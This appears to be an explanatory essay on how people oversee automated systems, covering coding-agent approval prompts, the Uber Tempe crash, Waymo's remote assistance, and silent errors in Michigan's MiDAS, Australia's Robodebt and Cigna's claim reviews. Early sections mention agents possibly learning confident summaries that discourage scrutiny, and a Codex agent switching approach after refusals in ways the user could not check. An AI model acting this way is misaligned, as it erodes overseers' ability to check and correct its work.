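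*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied users of several agents by interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee explained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

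Many of these people supervised in other ways. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected agents during the work, 52% checked the result at the end, and 51% set limits beforehand. But 40% also let agents run with little active monitoring. People could give more than one answer, depending on the task. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some code, described testing and shipping it without reading any of it.

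The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it probably understates how often people skip checks. Even so, its results make it unlikely that supervision has disappeared completely. When version control can undo an agent's edits, checking them at the end may work as well as approving them beforehand, and it takes much less time. But a check at the end doesn't help if the agent has already sent a password to an outside website.

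### Is the design of agents to blame?

Mitchell and colleagues agree that approval prompts work badly, but they blame the way companies build agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Users have to judge all of this while doing their own work, and interfaces do little to help them keep track. As a result, Mitchell and colleagues write, "oversight degrades the overseer", who grows tired and loses practice.

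They also warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents trained on those approvals may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look. There is no direct evidence that this has happened to coding agents, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a 97% approval rate as a sign that users are satisfied.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that following a plan while an agent carries it out is much harder than judging a search result. Claude Code's users did adapt in a sense, often by switching off the permission prompts.

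Several of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals would make agents easier to supervise. Developers could limit what an agent may do without asking, group related actions for the user to review together, and have software check whatever needs no judgement. Companies have already adopted versions of these proposals. Codex's sandbox removed 9,280 of the 10,000 possible interruptions in OpenAI's snapshot, and reviewing a plan lets a user judge many actions at once.

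Other proposals would require more effort from users and employers. Users would write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind. Employers would schedule breaks, have people practise without AI, and assign reviews to someone who does not benefit from the output. They would also plant errors to check whether reviewers were still reading, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

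These measures may well catch more errors, but they use up the time that automation was supposed to save. A programmer working alone can turn them off as easily as an approval prompt. An employer can require them, but has to pay for the extra hours of work. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

Better design could avoid this trade-off by making each minute of checking more effective. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests and decided faster when they saw the combined effect of the agent's actions stated than when they saw the same facts listed in chronological order. The gain in safety is uncertain, and there was no gain when the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps. In those cases, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design.

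Letting people set rules in advance can also backfire. Yan asked a separate group to set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still led to prompts. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who were asked about every action. When prompted about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan had recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

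A better interface may not fix some problems with oversight. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. A new interface let them choose which conversations to review and share examples with each other, which made the work more interesting, but they still doubted that their work made a difference. The study did not measure how many errors they caught, and eight people are too few to generalise from.

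A programmer who refuses a command knows that it did not run, but may not know whether the agent's next actions respect the refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and took a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals without reading everything Codex did next.

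## What happened when each self-driving car had its own supervisor?

Companies have often tested self-driving cars with a safety driver, a person who sits behind the wheel, watches the car drive itself and takes over if something goes wrong. A taxi business cannot keep safety drivers for long. They cost as much per hour as ordinary drivers, and the owner must also pay for the car's sensors and computers, so each ride costs more than one in an ordinary taxi. A developer can accept this for a while because it is paying to learn how its software behaves. In March 2018, Uber employed 254 vehicle operators in Tempe, Arizona, for 40 test cars.

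### The Tempe crash

Uber reduced supervision while it was still testing. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the other sat beside them with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes easier to take, and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The company told federal accident investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

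About five months later, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept the phone, once for 26.5 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
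|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back from braking for one second | Looking down |
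| 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not planned for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although operators encountered them regularly.

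Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, the car slowed gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Uber expected the operator to handle real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

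The safety driver was therefore part of the design. Engineers could let the software hold back from braking because a person was supposed to do it, which made the car more dangerous when that person wasn't watching. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, for reasons such as possible interference between the two radar systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. Assuming ideal sensors, its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

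The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as one of the contributing factors.

Uber pointed a camera at the operator in each car, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of the operator in the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

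Checking on her would have taken very little time, because her inattention was common, unlike the software's dangerous errors. If a manager had looked at ten random moments when the car was moving on that trip, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one showed her looking down. That would have been a reason to look at more of the recording, though not proof that she was watching television.

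When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a system that sounded a chime and notified a manager when the person in that seat looked away for several seconds. It also restricted the tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. These changes addressed much of what had gone wrong, but each car now used twice the labour of an ordinary taxi.

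Earlier in the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was handing back control, and she took control three seconds later. One incident is weak evidence, but it fits the laboratory finding that people are poor at watching for rare faults. Someone who only responds to alerts doesn't have to watch all the time and can look after more than one car.

### How many cars can one person supervise?

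Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a machine runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to deal with it. Each machine needs one interaction per cycle, so the formula gives the number of interactions that fit into one cycle.

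If a machine's neglect time is zero, a person can operate only one at a time, which is a fan-out of one. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses ordinary driving as an example. The driver has to steer almost the whole time the car is moving, so nobody can drive two cars at once. A safety driver is in nearly the same position, even if the car usually makes no mistakes for hours. Uber's car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it crashed, but its operator could not safely look away for five seconds. A car has a long neglect time only if it very rarely makes dangerous mistakes, or if it can detect that it is in difficulty and wait safely for help.

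Suppose a car runs for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of help. Fan-out is (30 + 1)/1, or 31 cars. But this works only if the cars take turns, so that each one needs help just as the person finishes with the last. In practice, some calls overlap and some minutes pass without any. If both times vary randomly around their averages, standard queueing theory gives these results:

| Cars per person | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts |
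|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 seconds |
| 15 | 47% | 44 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| 31 | 89% | 4 minutes |

The calculation assumes exponential distributions, so short times are common and long ones occasional. An owner who wants passengers to wait less than a minute can assign each supervisor only about half as many cars as the formula suggests, and has to pay supervisors for the time when nobody calls.

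A large team that shares all its calls wastes less time, because one person may be free while another is busy. But sharing helps much less when many cars call for the same reason. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. Whatever the cause in that case, a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights could make hundreds of cars request help within minutes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are, and can add staff or reduce the number of cars available if they are overloaded.

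People also use machines more cautiously than the formula assumes. Olsen and Wood found that simulated robots could run alone for much longer than users actually left them. Users stepped in early if they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to solve a problem. Adding robots can also lengthen each interaction, since the user has to choose which one to help and work out what it was doing. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

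### How Waymo supervises its cars

Waymo's robotaxis normally carry no safety driver. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool of remote staff. One of them might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle, and return to the pool. This usually takes seconds, and in most cases the software resolves the question before anyone replies. The staff don't watch the cars between requests, and the software can reject their advice.

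They also cannot steer, brake or accelerate, with one exception. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo told Senator Markey in February 2026 that nobody had ever used this outside training.

Remote driving, by contrast, requires a driver to watch the road continuously over a fast, reliable connection, so it moves the driver out of the car without saving any of the driver's time. Tesla allows it as a last resort. Its remote staff can take control of a car that has stopped or is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. A company that uses remote driving only to move stuck cars can still have far fewer staff than cars.

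Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43 cars. This is the latest ratio that can be calculated from the company's published figures. The number of cars driving per person is lower, because some are always charging, parked or under repair. The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If the cars averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 were moving at any time, or 23 for each person on duty.

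With a safety driver in every moving car, Waymo would have needed about 1,600 people on duty instead of 70 remote staff. If the remote staff were paid $25 an hour, remote assistance would cost about $1.10 per moving car per hour. The actual cost may be lower, since about half of them work in the Philippines. But the estimate excludes mechanics, cleaners and other fleet support workers, who Waymo says far outnumber the remote staff.

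The ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for this figure, and all refused to give it (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). The staffing figures set only a loose upper limit. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one for every three miles Waymo's fleet drove. The real number could be a small fraction of that. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen, but it treats the figures as a trade secret.

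Markey's office argues that frequent requests for help would undermine the companies' claims that their cars are autonomous. That is a fair objection to the advertising, but it matters less for the cost of supervision, because owners pay for staff hours and Waymo needs few per car, however many questions its staff answer.

A more serious weakness is that the software has to detect a problem before the car can get help. If it classifies a closed road as open, it won't request help, and nobody is watching. The remote staff can also be wrong, and the software doesn't always reject their bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an NTSB finding that a Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote staff member.

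Some services still had a person in the car when Waymo disclosed its figures. Sims reported in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Tesla's robotaxis still had a human monitor in each vehicle in February 2026. Markey's office wrote in March that Motional's cars also typically ran with a person on board. Such services employ remote staff as well, so they use more labour per ride than an ordinary taxi. The extra labour is a testing expense, which may be sensible for a company that doesn't yet know how often its software fails.

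### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids relying on Waymo's judgment of blame, but it still depends on Waymo's estimate of how often people would have crashed on similar roads. Because the cars had remote staff, the result does not show how safe they would be without help.

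The mileage is enough to compare injury crashes, but barely enough to conclude much about deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year over roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one death per 80 million miles. By the calculation used earlier for clean audits, a fleet would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than this.

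A good average can also hide a specific weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo said that the construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway service in other states but continued to operate on ordinary streets.

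Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because the software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The DMV said the November incidents happened after Waymo made corrections. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, so the cars were becoming safer on average while this fault persisted.

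Waymo told CBS News that it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The company went back to one supervisor per car for the task its software had failed at.

Waymo's record is good evidence that an owner can remove the safety driver from each car without causing more injuries, if the software is reliable enough. But Waymo collected these data after it removed the safety drivers, so the data cannot have justified the first driverless rides. They support continuing the service and expanding it on roads like those where the cars have already driven. They are weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations such as a freeway closure, which may account for very few of the 270 million miles.

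Robotaxi companies also find it hard to keep their errors private. They must report crashes to US regulators, who publish the reports. After a Waymo hit a student who reported only minor injuries, the NTSB and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigations. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times. Even when nobody is hurt, other people on the road can see what a car does. A video of the Waymo trying to pass the highway patrol spread widely on social media.

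The freeway ban also penalized Waymo for errors that had put construction workers at risk. In the insurance office, a wrongly refused claim is hard to tell from a correctly refused one. Nobody films it, and the insurer usually has no duty to report it.

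## Who notices the errors when nobody is checking?

People notice some errors without looking for them, such as a car crash or a missed salary payment, which the employee complains about within days. Other errors go unnoticed unless someone checks, as when an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, or when a program fails to flag a fraud.

People usually notice visible errors even after supervision stops, contrary to step 5 of the argument. Whether step 5 is true of silent errors depends on whether the people affected can find them and make the owner correct them.

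### How a bad program can have a good record

Suppose the insurance office's program pays 800 of 1,000 claims and refuses 200, and that 40 of the payments and 40 of the refusals are wrong. If one in ten of the wrongly refused claimants appeals and wins, and none of the wrongly paid claimants writes in, the office learns of four errors. Its records then show that the program is right 99.6% of the time, when the true figure is 92%. If the office makes appeals harder, so that only one in twenty of the wrongly refused claimants wins, the recorded figure rises to 99.8%.

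Lenders have a similar problem, because they learn whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay. A program approves 500, of whom 490 repay, so the lender sees a success rate of 98%. But the 500 rejected applicants include 410 who would also have repaid, so the program was right about only 580 of the 1,000. The lender could discover this by lending to a random few of the people the program rejects, but it would lose money on those who default.

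When the US government introduced software to rate veterans' disabilities, staff overrode only 2% of 1.4 million automated ratings, according to a paper by the judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar that Charette summarises in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The software awarded significantly higher benefits than human raters would have approved, so the override rate was a poor measure of its errors.

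### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency once used a 30-year-old computer system, and a person had to review every accusation of fraud. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency was deep in debt after the 2008 recession, and that the state's auditor found it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. In October 2013 the agency switched to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Charette reports that one aim was to cut more than 400 jobs, about a third of the staff.

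*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a person's claim, MiDAS sent that person a questionnaire. If the person did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the person also indicated that they had not meant to give false information. MiDAS could not judge intent, so it could not distinguish fraud from a mistake.

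The person then had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS billed them for the money, plus interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount. The agency could take what they owed from their tax refunds and wages. One claimant, who said she had never seen the questionnaire, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

A consulting firm had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions and an examiner review each one. The agency automated the decisions instead. The firm's plan might not have worked well either, because examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with MiDAS, so agreeing would have been quicker.

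Lawyers and advocates for the unemployed were the first to notice the errors, because they saw a surge in appeals and kept winning them. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project to help claimants, said in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) that almost every case he had seen go before a judge was dismissed. He and a colleague had already sent a report to the US Department of Labor. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Officials should have known about a problem with the data more than a year earlier, according to records described by Government Technology.

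The agency then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, which is rare and very informative. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also taken part. Together that is about 44,000 reversals. Only 4,955 cases from the period had ended in an appeal, so for each of those there were about nine unfounded findings that nobody had challenged. (The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases the agency reviewed, as reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).)

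In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals among these cases, the agency had spread a person's wages evenly over a quarter to show that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many were slow to do, so the review probably cleared some people who had committed fraud. The review shows that the agency lacked grounds for most of its accusations, but it does not show that the accused were innocent.

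The 44% figure also casts doubt on how much the investigators added. Staff could make fraud findings themselves, but they used the same decision rules as MiDAS, and a person who applies a faulty rule by hand gets the same wrong answer as the computer.

The errors first harmed the accused, who lost wages and tax refunds and, in some cases, their homes. The agency later refunded more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had ended, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. Many others could not take part because the case was open only to people from whom the agency had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, by which time MiDAS had been running for 17 months (State of Michigan, 2022).

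### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged wages, but for far more people. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, get more detailed pay records from the employer.

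Robodebt dropped these inquiries. The department sent recipients the employer's figure and asked them to explain the difference online. If they confirmed the figure or did not reply, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights of the period, often a whole year, and calculated a debt. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The system would assign A$500 of income to each fortnight they had earned nothing, and they could be told to repay benefits they had been fully entitled to.

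The department had planned 866,857 of these reviews for the first three tax years, and the government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its officers used to investigate in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

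A pilot in 2015 had already shown the flaw. Only about 40% of recipients made contact. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the Commission's conclusion that 60% of the planned reviews could therefore be expected to produce debts that were probably wrong. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. A whistleblower reported that staff were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already supplied.

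People soon noticed these errors. Within four months of the full launch, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the national council of welfare organisations had written to the minister to explain why averaging failed. Yet the government did not stop relying on averaging alone until November 2019, more than four and a half years after the pilot began, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Step 5 therefore needs a qualification, because the errors did as much damage after people noticed them as before.

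The scheme survived appeals because the department dealt with them one at a time. In several cases, members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on the method.

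The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also investigated the scheme and reported in April 2017 that its debts were accurate on the available information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during that investigation. It made a similar finding against another official, who had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence.

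The Royal Commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off another A$1.751 billion. Taxpayers funded the refunds, but recipients had gone without the money in the meantime. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. The scheme also saved less labour than planned, because the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer the enquiries it caused.

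### Cigna's batches of refusals

Michigan and Australia removed the person who checked. The American health insurer Cigna kept a doctor in the process, as US insurance rules require before a company refuses a claim on medical grounds. But in March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors refuse claims without opening the patient's file. Company records showed that over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 payment requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a month.

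At that rate, the 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each file. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) explains that an algorithm flagged tests that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed off the refusals in batches, so the average does not mean that a doctor glanced at every claim for a second. This is nominal review, since a doctor who has not opened the file cannot know whether the patient needed the test for another reason.

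Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. Both accounts could be true, because a program that compares codes can approve matches as quickly as it flags mismatches.

Cigna had adopted the system more than a decade before the story appeared, and it came to light only through internal records and former employees. Meanwhile, patients received unexpected bills. According to former employees, the tests on the PxDx list typically cost a few hundred dollars each, and the company knew that many patients would pay rather than appeal.

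The records do not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. Some tests are unnecessary for the diagnosis on the claim, and comparing the codes may be enough to identify them. The case is therefore strong evidence that an owner will cut supervision to almost nothing, as step 4 predicts, but weak evidence of how many errors followed.

### Appeals as a substitute for supervision

In all three cases, the owner stopped checking decisions and left that to the people affected, who could appeal. This can be reasonable. A recipient knows which weeks they worked and may have the payslips, whereas an officer would have to write to the employer. If the letter is clear and an appeal takes ten minutes, the recipient may well be the person who can check the decision most easily.

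But in Michigan and Australia, many people never saw the letters or could not understand them. Michigan posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had stopped claiming benefits and no longer had much reason to log in. In another case before the federal court, the agency collected nearly $6,000 from a claimant's wages and tax refunds while its letters to her were coming back as undeliverable. She later admitted the fraud in a settlement, but the agency would have treated an innocent person with an outdated address the same way. Australia's Robodebt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt.

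An appeal may also not be worth the patient's time. If appealing a $300 bill takes five hours of phone calls and paperwork, a patient with an even chance of winning earns $30 an hour on average. With a one-in-five chance, they earn $12 an hour. Many sensible people would pay the bill, and the insurer would never learn that it had made a mistake.

Michigan's figures suggest that a lack of appeals is poor evidence that people accept an automated system's decisions. A state audit in February 2016 found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When the agency reviewed the computer's unappealed findings, it upheld 15%. Judges and agency staff may have applied different standards, but the people who didn't appeal had apparently been accused with almost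 as little reason as those who did.

A right of appeal can protect officials even if few people use it. Michigan's claimants could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and finally the state courts. In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to two of the agency's supervisors in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). The court reasoned partly that the four remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed several times before they lost any money.

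Appeals also don't catch errors in the claimant's favour. Between January 2020 and October 2022, the Michigan agency paid more than $245 million on claims from people who were not eligible, some of them in prison, according to Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023). Only a state audit revealed the total. An agency that adjusted its software only in response to appeals would make the software more lenient each year and never learn how much it was overpaying.

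### Would human caseworkers have done better?

Caseworkers also make silent errors. Before MiDAS, the Michigan agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years, and its consultants found that staff were reluctant to call a claim fraudulent because the punishment seemed too harsh. Claimants had no reason to complain about either failure. Human decisions remained unreliable after the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. People tend to appeal decisions that look wrong, and they often bring new facts to the hearing, so the error rate across all decisions was probably much lower. But nobody reviewed the unappealed human decisions from before MiDAS as thoroughly as the automated ones.

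Automated errors also have an advantage over human ones because they are uniform. If fifty caseworkers each misunderstand a different rule, somebody has to reopen every file to find out who was harmed. A program applies the same wrong rule to everyone, so its owner can search for all the affected cases. Once the Australian government accepted that averaging could not prove a debt, it could cancel every debt based on averaging, including those of people who had never complained. Uniformity also makes a faulty rule easy to find before launch. The department could have compared averaged income with actual income in a hundred closed files for which officers had obtained payslips.

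Software can also leave a better record of who made a decision than a paper file, where a signature would be much harder to question. MiDAS put the word "batch" beside each step it took automatically. In the federal lawsuit, an agency witness gave the opinion that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one claimant. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan pointed out that every step was marked "batch" and that the steps had followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

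These advantages help only if the system's owner wants to find the errors. Australia could have cancelled the debts in bulk in early 2017, when the flaw was public, but it didn't do so until 2020. In the meantime, uniformity made things worse, because the system applied the flawed rule to hundreds of thousands of people, where one careless officer might have applied it to a few hundred.

### How common are errors that nobody finds?

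Scandals are a poor guide to how common bad systems are, because they include only the systems that somebody exposed. Ten scandals could mean that there were ten bad systems and all were exposed, or that there were 500 and only ten were. MiDAS and Robodebt were unusually easy to expose because they demanded money from tens of thousands of people within months, and some of those people went to lawyers, journalists or members of parliament. A program that wrongly refuses 2% of small claims might run for decades without attracting attention. But newspapers seldom report on benefits systems that work, so a reader who knows only the scandals could just as easily overestimate the problem.

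Michigan's review avoids part of this difficulty because it covered every unappealed fraud finding, not only those that drew complaints. But the system was already known to be faulty, and a review of fraud findings could not count the frauds that MiDAS missed.

To measure both kinds of error, an auditor has to draw cases at random, whatever the outcome and whether or not anybody complained. A later state audit of MiDAS partly did this. Auditors sampled 25 cases of misrepresentation and found that the agency had set the wrong penalty or none at all in 84% of them, which they blamed on incorrect programming, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. If the sample was random, the true share was probably between 64% and 95%, so even 25 cases were enough to show a serious problem. Across all cases, the agency had set the penalty too low about half the time.

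Auditors can check refusals too. Under a US Department of Labor programme called Benefit Accuracy Measurement, state investigators re-examine random samples of paid and denied unemployment claims. The samples include decisions by people as well as by software, so they don't by themselves show which makes more mistakes.

The insurance office could run a similar audit on its own program. If a clerk rechecked 300 randomly chosen refusals and found 30 of them wrong, the office would know that the program's error rate on refusals was about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points. The clerk would have to decide each claim without seeing the program's answer, to avoid being swayed by it, so the audit would take the full ten minutes per claim, or 50 hours. To compare the program with its own staff, the office would need another 50 hours to recheck 300 of their refusals. The two audits would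 take little labour compared with what the program saves, but an insurer has little reason to run them when it keeps the money from every wrongful refusal.

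## Do laws that require human oversight change the outcome?

Legislators have tried to give owners a reason to check their systems, mostly by requiring a person to take part in the decision.

### What the rules require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but even then they can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

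*Better decision-making with AI* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that Article 22 stops applying once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. Under European regulators' guidelines, a token gesture does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

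Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants, creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. The makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

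These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 to state that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. This was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

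Washington State passed a law in 2020 that lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". The law defines this as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision.

All three laws specify what kind of person must be involved and what that person must be able to do, but none sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors the person must catch.

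### What a reviewer costs and what the owner gets

Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 automated decisions a month, and a full-time reviewer, at €30 an hour, has 150 hours to check them.

| Time per decision | Hours a month | Full-time reviewers | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 83 | 0.6 | €2,500 |
| 10 minutes | 1,667 | 11.1 | €50,000 |

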